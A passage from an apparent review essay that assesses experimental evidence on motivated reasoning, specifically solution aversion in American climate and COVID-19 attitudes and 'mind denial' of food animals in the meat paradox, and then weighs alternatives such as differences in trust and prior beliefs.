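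The article presented geoengineering as a supplement to limits on carbon dioxide emissions, so a participant who accepted the science still faced the same regulations, plus a new technology. If acceptance depended on how unwelcome the remedy was, it is not obvious why this should have increased acceptance. Kahan's own theory explains the result more easily. On that theory, people ask what kind of person a piece of science seems to favour, and enterprising readers take a story about human ingenuity as a sign that climate science is not an attack on people like them.

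The climate website Skeptical Science made a different criticism in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (2015), arguing that the experiment's newspaper article "bears no relation to mainstream scientific opinion on geoengineering", or even to what its advocates think. This is a serious objection to using the result as advice for communicators, who would have to describe geoengineering honestly, but it matters less for the psychological question. If a made-up remedy changes how people assess unrelated evidence, it has still influenced their beliefs, although a more realistic description that included the risks might influence them less.

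Most later work on geoengineering has been about moral hazard, the worry that people will make less effort to cut emissions once they hear of a backup plan. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, list earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions. In another, it increased support for a carbon tax, and a third showed no effect on willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy.

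In their own preregistered experiment, with 2,284 American participants, they hid the purpose by mixing the climate text with texts on abortion and gene editing. One group read about climate change and geoengineering, another about climate change and ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third about racism. Average support for a carbon tax was 3.71, 3.81 and 3.80 out of 5, respectively. The shares who gave some of their earnings from the experiment to a climate charity were 15.4%, 14.3% and 14.8%. Neither difference was significant.

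Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore. These ruled out a change in carbon tax support of more than about 0.21 points on the five-point scale, which is good evidence against a sizeable moral hazard.

This result does not contradict Kahan and colleagues' finding, because the two experiments measured different things. Reading about geoengineering could make someone more willing to accept climate science without making them less opposed to a carbon tax.

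Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo asked participants whether they believed in human-caused climate change, but used the answers as a control variable. If that question came after the texts, their data could test solution aversion fairly well. About 24% of the sample was conservative, so there were probably about 210 conservatives in the geoengineering group and 160 in the group that read about cutting emissions. Comparing the beliefs of conservatives in the two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

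### Sandbags and emissions

American conservatives might also find adaptation to climate change, such as stronger building codes and flood defences, easier to accept than mitigation, which means cutting emissions. Bayes, Molden and Druckman's preregistered study, *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (2025), surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024. Half answered questions about adapting to extreme weather, and the other half answered the same questions with an added phrase that blamed the weather on human-induced climate change. Everyone then answered matching questions about mitigation.

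| Average rating | Adapting to extreme weather | Adapting to extreme weather caused by climate change | Mitigation (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.34 | 4.22 and 4.23 |
| Policy support (1 to 7) | 4.59 | 4.23 | 4.18 and 4.17 |
| Intended behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.67 | 2.99 and 2.96 |

Republicans rated adaptation higher than mitigation on beliefs and policy, mainly when climate change was not mentioned. But they were less likely to plan on adapting than on reducing their own emissions. Bayes and colleagues suggest this may be because sandbags and extra insurance cost money, while efficient light bulbs save it.

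The difference in the beliefs row has a simpler explanation than people accepting a problem more readily when its remedy is milder, because the two sets of questions asked about different claims. The adaptation questions asked whether harm from extreme weather was getting worse, while the mitigation questions asked whether climate change was happening and whether humans were causing it. A person can consistently say yes to the first and no to the others. Adding "because of human-induced climate change" to "the harm is getting worse" also makes the claim stronger, so fewer people should accept it, whatever they wish were true. Both sets of questions also asked how important the issue was and whether people should do more about it, which are not purely factual matters.

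In the policy row, the remedies stayed the same, and they included building regulations and compulsory insurance for some businesses. Republicans supported these measures less when the survey tied them to climate change (d = 0.22). This is the reverse of solution aversion, because doubt about the problem, or dislike of it, led to opposition to the remedy. Some of the correlation between dislike of climate policy and disbelief in climate change must arise this way.

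Party attachment seems to matter as well. Among the 68% of participants who identified strongly as Republicans, mentioning climate change lowered support for adaptation policies from 4.51 to 4.02. Among the rest, it made almost no difference (4.75 against 4.67). This pattern would fit Kahan's view, that people protect their standing in a group, better than Campbell's view, that ideology matters and party does not. However, the comparison was exploratory, and the difference between strong and weak Republicans in their response to the wording was not statistically significant. Splitting a sample into subgroups creates more chances to find a difference by luck and leaves fewer people with whom to measure it, so this result needs a separate test.

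### Seventy-six experiments

*Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 396 results from 76 experiments with 76,033 participants. The average effect of an intervention was g = 0.08, where g is d corrected for small samples. At that size, a random person who received an intervention would give a higher rating than a random person from the control group about 52% of the time.

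Rode and colleagues found that political affiliation made no significant difference to how people responded to the messages. They had expected conservatives to respond less than liberals, on the theory that conservatives would reject unwelcome information. The type of message also made no significant difference, whether it concerned scientific consensus, religion, national security or the economy.

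The meta-analysis's effect size of 0.08 does not measure solution aversion, and its results do not show that solution aversion is equally common on both sides. It pools messages of every kind, most of which did not vary the remedy. Even its economic category combines arguments that the free market can stop climate change with warnings that climate change will damage the economy, because there were too few experiments to separate them. It also excludes experiments without a control group, such as Study 2. An unwelcome remedy might therefore lower conservatives' belief considerably without changing the average much.

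It also found that messages changed belief in climate change more than they changed support for policies, so a null result for policy support, such as Bernauer and McGrath's, does not rule out a small effect on belief. Messages designed to create doubt had stronger effects than messages designed to reduce it. Most follow-up studies of solution aversion have tried to raise belief with an attractive remedy or argument. If belief is easier to weaken than to strengthen, these studies were less likely to find an effect than studies that tried to lower it.

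### A rough size for the effect

The meta-analysis can nevertheless serve as a starting point for an estimate, since it shows how far a short text usually moves American opinion on the climate. One way to combine it with Study 2 is to weight each by its precision:

estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the typical effect, 0.08, and s is how much true effects vary from one kind of message to another. x is the effect in Study 2, about 0.8, and e is its standard error, about 0.33. Rode and colleagues expect the effect of a new intervention to fall between −0.04 and 0.19, which implies that s is about 0.06. The formula then gives an estimate of 0.10, which is close to the typical effect because Study 2 had only 40 people and so gets little weight.

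That may be too harsh. Campbell and Kay targeted one group's specific objection, and they compared a welcome remedy with an unwelcome one, which should produce a bigger gap than comparing either with no remedy. Raising s to 0.2, to allow for the possibility that such experiments are unusually powerful, raises the estimate to 0.27. The COVID-19 result is a reason to move the estimate away from zero, but the samples are too small to justify going much higher.

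So d is plausibly between 0.1 and 0.3 among people who dislike one remedy and like the other. If about half of them believe in the problem to begin with, the gap is roughly 4 to 12 people in every hundred, compared with 35 in Study 2. These figures depend on a judgement about s, and a good replication would quickly replace them. Like the gap in Study 2, they combine any drop in belief caused by the unwelcome remedy with any rise caused by the welcome one.

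An existing design could separate the two. In *Controversy matters*, participants read an opinion piece by a scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the dangers, another added a call for laws to warn the public, and the third added a call for laws to regulate and mandate solutions. The researchers were interested in the scientist's credibility, but measuring belief in the danger with the same three versions would show whether calling for mandates lowers that belief compared with giving information alone. Detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between any two versions would take about 390 opponents of regulation per version, or nearly 1,200 for each topic.

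Effects outside the laboratory are probably smaller, because people can ignore a message that an experiment would make them read. In *Not Getting the Message on Climate?*, Carnes and Henderson (2025) studied a large postal campaign by a group that promotes conservative solutions to climate change, and identified inattention as a key barrier. But a voter may hear about carbon taxes every week for years, and no experiment has measured how that affects belief.

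The evidence is also narrower than the theory. It is most consistent for American conservatives reading about government regulation, who show the same pattern for climate change, air pollution and COVID-19. Only Campbell and Kay's experiment on gun control suggests that people on the left play down a problem when they dislike the remedy, and its two articles also disagreed about the violence itself. It is reasonable to expect liberals to do this too, since motivated reasoning is widespread, but the experiments have not yet established it.

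## Experiments on eating animals and denying them minds

Nobody seems to have repeated Campbell and Kay's experiment with climate speeches on a large scale, but researchers have done so for the best-known experiments on the meat paradox. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, reported three studies in which people attributed less mind to animals that they or others eat. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two with 959 American meat eaters and got similar results. They left out the third, in which people rated an animal while waiting to eat its meat, though it is the most direct test of whether wanting to eat an animal lowers people's opinion of its mind.

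### From appetite to relief

Bastian and Loughnan (2017), in *Resolving the meat-paradox*, explain mind denial as a way of reducing cognitive dissonance. Their account amounts to a sequence of five steps:

1. People like meat and intend to go on eating it.
2. They also dislike harming animals, at least animals that can suffer.
3. A reminder that meat comes from such animals makes them uncomfortable, because it is hard to square with being a good person.
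4. They lower their estimate of the animal's mind, which makes the harm seem smaller.
5. They feel better and carry on eating meat.

The first step hardly needs an experiment, since Bastian and Loughnan report that about 97% of Americans eat meat. Study 1 of the 2012 paper addresses the dislike of harm by testing whether people feel worse about eating animals they think have more of a mind. Studies 2 and 3 try to create the conflict, one with a reminder of slaughter and the other with a plate of meat, and measure whether people then rate animals as having less of a mind. The evidence is weakest for discomfort and relief, because few experiments have measured people's mood.

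### Minds and edibility

In Study 1, 63 meat-eating psychology students in Australia rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies. They scored each animal from 1 to 7 on ten mental capacities, including pain, fear, memory and planning. They also rated whether they would eat the animal, how bad they would feel about eating it and how morally wrong it would be.

Across the 32 animals, average mind ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with feeling bad about eating the animal and 0.80 with thinking it wrong to eat it. Jacobs and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 and 0.83. Rating everything in one sitting may have inflated these very high correlations, but they are still good evidence that thinking an animal has more of a mind makes people less comfortable eating it.

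The correlation between how much mind people attributed to an animal and their willingness to eat it was −0.42 in the original study and −0.45 in the replication. This finding is less solid than the close match suggests. Both teams averaged everyone's ratings of each animal before calculating the correlation, so the sample size is 32 animals, however many people rated them. The replication's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.69 to −0.12, almost as wide as the original's. Thirty of the animals were the same in both studies, so the match mainly shows that American adults ranked this set of animals much as Australian students had about a decade earlier.

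A different set of animals might give a different result. The list included fish and chickens, which people eat and credit with relatively little mind, along with dogs, dolphins and gorillas, which few Australians or Americans would eat. Jacobs and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Possidónio and colleagues that used mostly mammals and birds and found no link between mind and edibility. They also cite Ruby and Heine (2012), who found that people felt more disgust at the thought of eating animals they considered intelligent. In the open peer review of the replication, which appears with Chambers (2024), *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"*, the reviewer Florian Lange asked whether thirty invertebrates would produce the same result. Nobody knows. The correlation also doesn't show whether eating animals leads people to credit them with less mind or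 the reverse.

Averaging ratings across people also hides differences between them. When Jacobs and colleagues averaged each person's ratings across animals instead, people who attributed more mind to animals were barely less willing to eat them (the correlation was −0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation). If appetite lowers mind attribution, one might expect a stronger correlation. But each person rated only eight animals, drawn at random from the list, and willingness to eat a sloth is little evidence of someone's attachment to beef.

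### Thinking of an animal as food

Experiments can test causation, which these correlations can't, by changing what people eat or read and then measuring their view of the animal. In the 2010 paper that coined the term "meat paradox", Loughnan and colleagues had participants eat either dried beef or dried nuts. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status.

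Eating beef also reduced the mental states that people attributed to the cow, but only indirectly. An indirect effect is an estimate of influence through an intermediate variable. If eating beef lowers one rating, and people who give lower answers on that rating also attribute less mind to the cow, part of the difference in mind attribution is counted as an effect of beef. This can happen even when the beef and nut groups give the cow similar mind ratings on average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that eating meat reduces moral concern than that it reduces mind attribution.

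Someone chewing beef has a stake in believing that cows do not suffer, but is also thinking of a cow as food. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, tried to isolate the effect of the category. They told 80 Americans about Bennett's tree kangaroo, an animal from Papua New Guinea that the participants had no prospect of eating. All four groups read that the species was numerous and bred quickly. They differed in what else they read:

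- nothing more
- that storms often knock the kangaroos out of trees and kill them
- that local people collect kangaroos killed in this way and cook them
- that local people hunt the kangaroos and cook them

Participants in both cooking groups thought the kangaroo would suffer less if harmed than participants who read only the basic facts did. Death in a storm made no difference on its own, and it did not matter whether people had hunted the kangaroo or found it dead. Pooling the two cooking groups and comparing them with the other two gives an effect equivalent to a d of about 0.9, but with 80 participants, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.4 and 1.4.

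Bratanova and colleagues suggest that classing an animal as food draws attention to its taste and tenderness and away from its suffering. Before giving their ratings, participants completed five sentences about the kangaroo. Those in the cooking groups mentioned its qualities as food 1.65 times on average, compared with 0.03 times in the other groups. This fits the explanation, although writing the sentences may also have strengthened the effect by focusing participants on flavour.

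Meat eaters may prefer to think that food animals in general suffer little, so the experiment may not have removed every motive. But any remaining motive must have been weak compared with that of someone about to eat meat, and the effect was not small. Some apparent mind denial may therefore occur without any wish to protect one's diet. An experiment that only compares an animal that will be eaten with one that won't cannot show whether that wish caused the denial.

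### Pasture or slaughterhouse

In Study 2 of the 2012 paper, Bastian and colleagues showed 66 meat-eating students a picture of a cow and a picture of a sheep, each surrounded by grass. The students read that the first animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time grazing, and that the second would go to an abattoir, where workers would kill and butcher it for supermarkets. For half of the students the grazing animal was the cow, and for the other half it was the sheep. After each picture, the students rated the animal on 15 mental capacities.

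The average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the one bound for slaughter (p = .002). Because the slaughter-bound animal always came second, people might have given lower ratings out of boredom. But 57 vegetarians who did the same task gave the two animals almost identical ratings, 5.06 and 5.07. They are an imperfect control group, since they were older and filled in the questionnaire near a vegetarian restaurant, but nothing suggests they were less prone to boredom.

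The replication by Jacobs and colleagues was a registered report, conducted online with participants who were 40 years old on average, about twice the age of the original students. They rated the grazing animal at 4.81 and the slaughter-bound animal at 4.66. The effect size d was 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.37, compared with 0.40 in the original. This is a good result by the standards of the field, since the median correlation in psychology shrank by more than half in the replications by Tyner and colleagues.

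However, this is not the usual kind of d. Every participant rated both animals, so the researchers divided the average drop by the standard deviation of people's individual changes, not by the standard deviation of the ratings:

d = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30

People differ a lot in how much mind they attribute to animals, but each person's two ratings tend to be close together. The changes therefore vary less than the ratings, so dividing by the spread of the changes gives a larger d. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.30 means that about 62% of people gave the slaughter-bound animal the lower rating and 38% the higher one, compared with an even split if the description had no effect. Dividing by the spread of the ratings instead gives a d of 0.15 for the replication and 0.26 for the original.

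A drop of 0.15 is roughly equivalent to everyone rating two of the 15 capacities one point lower, and the average was still above the midpoint of the scale. "Mind denial" is a strong name for this, because meat eaters slightly lowered their estimate of the animal's mind but did not conclude that it had none.

Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) ran two preregistered variations on the experiment in *Meating of the Minds*. Their participants, again American meat eaters, first chose a meat dish to cook in the following week. In the first variation, they then rated a cow or pig in a field and one they saw being slaughtered, in either order. They gave the slaughtered animal lower ratings, which is further evidence against boredom as the explanation.

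In the second variation, all participants first saw the picture of the animal in the field. Half then saw the slaughter picture. The other half saw the field picture again, with a text explaining that the animal was about to die for its meat, and this condition most closely matches the original experiment. Jacobs and colleagues calculated d from individual changes in ratings, while the values Tan and colleagues report are close to those calculated from the spread of the ratings. The table therefore shows both kinds of d.

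| Experiment | Meat eaters | Drop in mind rating (1 to 7 scale) | d from spread of ratings | d from individual changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, text | 66 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, text | 959 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Tan and colleagues, first variation, slaughter picture | 311 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Tan and colleagues, second variation, slaughter picture | 117 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
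| Tan and colleagues, second variation, text | 115 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

When measured the same way, the effect was about the same size in the replication (published as 0.30) and in Tan and colleagues' first variation (published as 0.15). The changes in ratings varied more in Tan and colleagues' data, perhaps because participants filled in long personality questionnaires between the two ratings.

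The failure of the text on its own is harder to dismiss. If it had lowered ratings as much as in the replication, a sample of 115 would have had roughly a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Participants in this variation rated cows or pigs in general, not the particular animal in the picture. General opinions may be harder to shift, but these ratings did fall among people who saw the slaughter picture. However, the difference between the picture and text groups was not statistically significant, and the replication had eight times as many participants. Most likely, the text has a small effect that does not appear every time. That would also fit with Kunst and Hohle (2016), which Tan and colleagues cite as having found no effect of such reminders.

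### Roast beef or apples

None of these experiments separates the wish to eat an animal from other effects of reading about its slaughter. Study 3 of the 2012 paper comes closest, because all participants thought about meat production but only some expected to eat meat.

Bastian and colleagues told 128 students that they were studying consumer behaviour. The students first rated the mind of either a cow or a sheep, supposedly for a separate pilot study, and then spent about 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Next, they saw a list of foods, some of them meat, and learned they would have to eat whatever the researchers gave them. Anyone who objected could instead spend 15 minutes crossing out the letter e in a passage. This dull alternative let people feel they had freely agreed to eat meat. Eight students left the study because they did not want to eat meat, so 120 remained.

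All 120 participants then wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. The researchers had told half of them that they would taste the meat they were writing about, and the other half that they would taste apples. A bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat sat on the table while they wrote. The experimenters then went to fetch plates and cutlery, and asked the participants to fill in another rating sheet while they waited, on their own mood and the mind of the animal they had written about.

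| Average mind rating (1 to 7) | Before | While waiting to eat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting apples | 4.40 | 4.38 | −0.02 |
| Expecting beef or lamb | 4.31 | 4.03 | −0.28 |

The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = .009), with a d of about 0.5 relative to the spread of individual changes. Both groups had spent an essay thinking about the animal as a source of meat, so classing it as food cannot by itself explain why only one group lowered its ratings. Everyone had also agreed to eat meat if asked, but the groups differed in whether they were about to eat it. This makes the result the best evidence that appetite or commitment lowers mind attribution.

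But the apple group's steady ratings do not fit well with the other experiments. In Study 2, a sentence about slaughter lowered ratings, but in Study 3 the apple group wrote a whole essay about meat production and their ratings did not fall. Bastian and colleagues suggest that the essay writers could avoid words like "killed" and "butchered", and that expecting apples let them briefly avoid thinking about their own diet. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. Bratanova and colleagues' finding also suggests that the apple group's ratings should have dropped somewhat, because those students were describing an animal as food. Perhaps cows and sheep are so familiar as food that an essay adds nothing, whereas the tree kangaroo was new to everyone.

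A replication of Study 3 would help settle this, but neither Jacobs and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report one. Jacobs and colleagues chose to replicate the first two studies because those were simpler and suited an online sample, and they recommend Study 3 for future work. Tan and colleagues included a weaker version of Study 3's main element by asking people to choose a meat dish to cook. But everyone in their experiments chose meat, so there was no comparison group expecting fruit.

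So far, the evidence that being about to eat meat lowers people's ratings of animals' minds, beyond the effect of thinking of an animal as food, comes mainly from 120 students at one Australian university. A new study would need about 550 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original, and the researchers would have to put real meat in front of them.

### Feeling better afterwards

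Study 3 also provided the first measurement of relief, the last step in the sequence. Students who had lowered their mind ratings more reported less negative emotion while they waited for the food. The correlation was −0.19 (p = .035), which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation in negative emotion.

The group expecting meat reported slightly more negative emotion than the group expecting apples, with averages of 2.03 and 1.84, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Bastian and colleagues' evidence for relief is therefore an indirect effect. Expecting meat went with a bigger drop in mind ratings, by 0.26 points, and each point of drop went with 0.45 points less negative emotion. Multiplying the two gives about 0.12 points of relief. On this model, the students waiting for meat would have felt a little worse if they had not lowered their ratings.

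They also argue that average mood should not have differed between the groups, because the students could lower their ratings of the animal's mind before they reported their feelings. This is consistent with the theory, but almost any average mood would have been. If the students waiting for meat had felt terrible, that would have counted as dissonance, and since they felt about the same as the others, the result can be explained by saying that they had already reduced it.

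The correlation has other possible explanations. Bastian and colleagues measured mood only once, so they could not tell whether anyone's mood had improved. Students who were untroubled from the start might have lowered their ratings most readily.

Tan and colleagues looked for the same link in both experiments. In the first, the correlation was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (r = 0.14, p = .068, sign reversed so that a positive value means relief). In the second, they measured mood before and after the reminder of slaughter, which deals with the problem of a single measurement. People whose mind ratings fell more had a smaller increase in negative emotion (r = 0.20, p = .002).

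Three samples show a weak link in the same direction, which gives some support to the idea that rating an animal's mind lower brings relief. The cause is still uncertain, because a person who cares little about pigs may both stay calm at the sight of slaughter and feel free to rate their minds lower. An experimenter could get closer to an answer by having half of the people waiting for roast beef report their mood before rating the animal's mind and the other half afterwards. If lowering the rating brings relief, the people who rated the animal first should feel better on average.

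### Who lowers their ratings most

Tan and colleagues reasoned that if discomfort drives mind denial, ratings of animals' minds should fall furthest among people who are strongly attached to meat, care a lot about animals, or find conflict and uncertainty hard to bear.

They tested more than thirty traits and subtraits in their first experiment, and seven predicted how far ratings fell. People lowered their ratings more if they scored low on openness/intellect, a broad trait covering curiosity and imagination, or if they had volatile emotions. Some results were the opposite of what was expected. For example, people who favour some groups dominating others tend to care less about animals, so they should have felt less conflict and lowered their ratings less, but they lowered them more.

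With that many tests, chance alone would produce one or two significant results, and Tan and colleagues did not correct for this, so they treated the findings as provisional. In the second experiment, they measured six of the seven traits again, and none significantly predicted the drop. Three other traits did, including attachment to meat. Ratings fell after the reminder of slaughter among people strongly attached to meat, but not among those weakly attached. The theory predicts this, but the first experiment had tested the same thing in a larger sample and found no reliable difference.

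Compassion and general agreeableness did not reliably affect the size of the drop in either experiment. This fits poorly with an account in which dislike of harm is half of the conflict. Tan and colleagues point out that very compassionate people may instead resolve the conflict by giving up meat, or may remain conflicted. They recruited only meat eaters, so their sample excluded anyone who had given up meat.

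In both experiments, people more attached to meat attributed less mind to the animals overall (correlations of −0.19 and −0.17), as did more conservative people. These traits thus predict how much mind people generally attribute to cows and pigs better than they predict how much that view changes after a reminder of slaughter.

People's usual diet is also associated with how much mind they attribute to animals. In *A comparison study of meat eaters and non-meat eaters on mind attribution*, meat eaters rated the mental capacities of food animals below those of pets, while people who did not eat meat saw almost no difference. Hankins (2024) covered a much wider range of animals and found that vegetarians and vegans attributed more mind to most of them. Some of the gap between diets may therefore reflect a generally higher opinion of animals, unrelated to which animals people eat.

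Ioannidou's *Minding some animals but not others* offers a more telling comparison because it includes people who consume some animal products but avoid others. The sample of 558 included omnivores, vegans, vegetarians and pescatarians, who eat fish but no other meat. Pescatarians rated the minds of aquatic animals lower, relative to those of farmed land animals, than the other groups did. Vegetarians and pescatarians attributed less mind to dairy cows than to beef cattle, and less to hens kept for eggs than to chickens kept for meat. Their moral concern differed in the same way.

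A difference in biology can hardly explain the cow result, because dairy cows and beef cattle belong to the same species. A general fondness for animals can't explain it either, since it would raise both ratings. The ratings vary with what each group consumes, as mind denial predicts. However, the participants chose their own diets, and some may have given up beef but not milk because of what they already believed.

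### Clever pigs

Playing down an animal's mind is only one way people justify eating it. Bastian and Loughnan describe others, such as regarding meat as natural or normal, which makes eating it feel less like a choice. They cite a survey of about 300 people in which Piazza and colleagues asked for three reasons why eating meat is acceptable. In the two studies in that paper, 17% to 23% of the reasons appealed to nature and 10% to 12% to normality. This may partly explain why the drops in mind ratings are small, because people who believe humans are meant to eat meat have less need to play down a cow's mind.

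People can also accept that an animal has a mind but give that fact less weight. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, tested this with intelligence. They began with "trablans", an invented species from another planet that nobody could have a stake in. Fifty-nine Americans read that trablans were either clever tool users or unable to learn simple rules, then imagined being one of the scientists who discovered them and voted on whether to hunt the animals for food. Of those told the trablans were clever, 94% voted against hunting, compared with 61% of the others. Participants' own diets made little difference to their judgments.

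In the second experiment, British pork eaters read a description of pigs, tapirs or trablans as either smarter than average or rather dim, using dogs as a comparison. The descriptions differed between animals only in the name, and all of them said that people somewhere farm and eat the animal, so that all three counted as food. Participants believed what they read, rating clever pigs at 5.55 out of 7 for intelligence, about the same as clever tapirs at 5.62. Intelligence raised the moral standing of tapirs and trablans but had no significant effect on that of pigs.

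Participants readily agreed that the pigs were intelligent, so they did not deny the animals' minds in the usual sense. But they did not let that intelligence affect how wrong they thought it was to eat the pigs. A questionnaire that measures only mind attribution would therefore make people seem less defensive about pork than they are.

The experiment was small, however, with fewer than 30 people per condition. It could reliably detect only a large difference between clever and dim pigs (a d of about 0.8), so intelligence may have had a smaller effect on pigs' moral standing that the experiment missed. People also know more about pigs than about tapirs, and their views on eating pork may be too settled for one paragraph to change, even if they have no motive to resist it.

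A third experiment suggests that settled views are not the whole explanation. Piazza and Loughnan found that meat eaters expected other people to show high moral concern for pigs after learning how intelligent the animals are, so they evidently saw why the information ought to matter. But when meat eaters learned about pigs' intelligence and answered for themselves, their concern remained low.

Outside a laboratory, people may not read such a description at all. Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022), in *Unpalatable truths*, asked 311 British meat eaters whether they would rather not know about the sentience of food animals. The more attached they were to meat, the more they preferred not to know (r = 0.26). In two further studies, with 429 participants in total, people more attached to meat were less interested in articles about intelligent pigs. Attachment to meat made little difference to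 their interest in articles about intelligent dogs or about what pigs cannot do, so a general lack of interest in animals does not explain the result. In the last two studies, people more attached to meat were also quicker to close internet pop-ups about the minds of food animals.

These are modest correlations with an existing attachment to meat. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's wish not to know. But the effects of avoidance can accumulate, which a single rating does not capture. Someone who avoids information about pigs' minds every time it comes up can keep a low opinion of those minds for decades without arguing against the evidence.

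## Motivated denial or reasonable inference

Meat lovers who skip articles about clever pigs but not ones about clever dogs very likely have a motive for doing so. The explanation is less clear when meat eaters rated a cow's mind lower after reading about slaughter, or when Republicans were less willing to accept climate science after a speech about regulation. They may have drawn a sensible inference from what they read, started out with different beliefs, or answered out of loyalty to their side. Where researchers only compared people with different diets, beliefs about animals may have shaped what people eat, rather than the reverse.

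### The remedy as a clue

A patient can reasonably take a gruelling treatment as a sign of a serious illness, because a doctor would rarely prescribe it for a mild one. Many people seem to have reasoned about COVID-19 in this way. Foad, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support for COVID-19 lockdown*, surveyed 212 people in the UK in June 2020 and 150 of them again in December. Participants rated their agreement, from −5 to 5, with statements such as the claim that COVID-19 must be serious because other illnesses do not lead to lockdowns. Average agreement was 3.03 in June and 2.58 in December. People who agreed more also supported lockdown policies more, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.70.

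These answers are weak evidence of how people formed their views. Anyone who thought COVID-19 was serious, for whatever reason, would find it awkward to disagree with a statement to that effect. Foad and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot confirm what caused what. But the inference itself makes sense. Governments have strong reasons to avoid lockdowns, so ordering one suggests that officials have seen something alarming. Lorraine Whitmarsh, one of the researchers, told the University of Bath that people would likewise be more inclined to see climate change as serious if governments adopted bold policies against it.

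This kind of inference works against solution aversion, so it cannot explain why the conservatives in *Not My Pandemic* played down the disease. If people infer severity from a remedy but also resist an unwelcome one, the two effects partly cancel out, and experiments will underestimate how much aversion to the remedy lowers belief in the problem.

A speaker risks almost nothing by calling for regulation, however, and listeners may learn more about the speaker than about the problem. *A darkening spring* (Priniski and Holyoak, 2022) analysed a survey of 628 Americans from 13 March 2020, just before the first wave of cases. Two attitudes reliably predicted taking the virus less seriously: distrust of Democratic politicians and fear of a COVID-19 vaccine, which did not yet exist. One vaccine item expressed a fear that the government would use the disease as an excuse to make vaccination compulsory.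 People may have doubted that the disease was serious because they dreaded a mandate, which would be solution aversion. But people who already thought the disease was mild had good reason to see a mandate as an excuse.

### Two readers and one message

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far differences in trust can go. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false:

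new odds = old odds × P(message if the claim is true) / P(message if the claim is false)

Suppose Anna and Ben each have a credence of 0.5 that a pollutant is dangerous, so their odds are 1 to 1. Both hear a campaigner call it dangerous and demand a ban. Anna thinks the campaigner would say this with probability 0.9 if the pollutant were dangerous and 0.1 if it were harmless. Her odds rise to 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. Ben agrees with the first figure, but suspects that the campaigner wants the ban regardless and would say the same with probability 0.8 if the pollutant were harmless. His odds rise to only 1.125 to 1, a credence of about 0.53. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and their credences can differ this much without either of them wanting a particular answer.

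Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, apply this reasoning to research on climate opinion. A person who rejects a scientific report may simply not trust scientists, perhaps because they believe scientists favour certain policies. Someone who thinks a speaker's interests are opposed to their own can even be sensible to shift their opinion in the opposite direction from the message. Druckman and McGrath argue that the existing climate studies can seldom distinguish motivated reasoning from differences in trust, but they do not conclude that motivated reasoning is rare.

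In Campbell and Kay's experiment with the two climate speeches, a Republican might have reasoned like Ben and distrusted the speaker who wanted regulation. But participants had also read the IPCC's warming estimate, so someone who ignored the speech altogether should have believed about as much as someone who read only the estimate. If the regulation speech pushed belief below that level, distrust of the speaker could not explain it, unless the speech also made readers suspicious of the IPCC. Campbell and Kay had no group that read only the estimate, so we can't tell from their data whether belief fell below that level.

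*Controversy matters* measured how proposing a remedy affected a scientist's credibility. A scientist who called for compulsory annual flu shots was rated 0.38 points less credible, on an eight-point scale, than one who only described the dangers of flu. Calling for limits on coastal development, a controversial response to severe weather, raised credibility by 0.26 points. For climate change, the controversial remedy made no difference, but proposing tax rebates for solar panels raised credibility by 0.29 points. The gap between the two climate remedies was 0.28 points, a d of about 0.2. Participants' politics did not explain the differences between topics.

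A shift in trust that small could hardly have produced the 35-point gap between Campbell and Kay's two groups of Republicans. But it could explain part of the much smaller effect that later research makes plausible.

The trust explanation also has a weakness, because it can fit almost any result. Whatever a group concludes from a message, some set of assumptions about the source will make the conclusion reasonable. The explanation is a real alternative to motivated reasoning only when researchers measure trust separately or hold it fixed. Ben may also distrust the campaigner partly because he dislikes the ban, in which case his dislike still affects his conclusion by lowering his trust.

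### Different starting points

Randomised experiments can also be affected by observational equivalence, the difficulty of telling what people want to be true from what they already believe. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard designs have this problem. In one, all participants read about the same research methods, but the research supports the politics of some and opposes the politics of others. In the other, all participants read the same information, but either a friendly or an unfriendly party endorses it.

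Random assignment does not solve the problem, because changing a study's conclusion changes both how pleasant it is and how well it fits with the reader's other beliefs. To attribute the result to motivation, researchers have to assume that the assignment affects reasoning only through motivation, which Tappin and colleagues call the excludability assumption.

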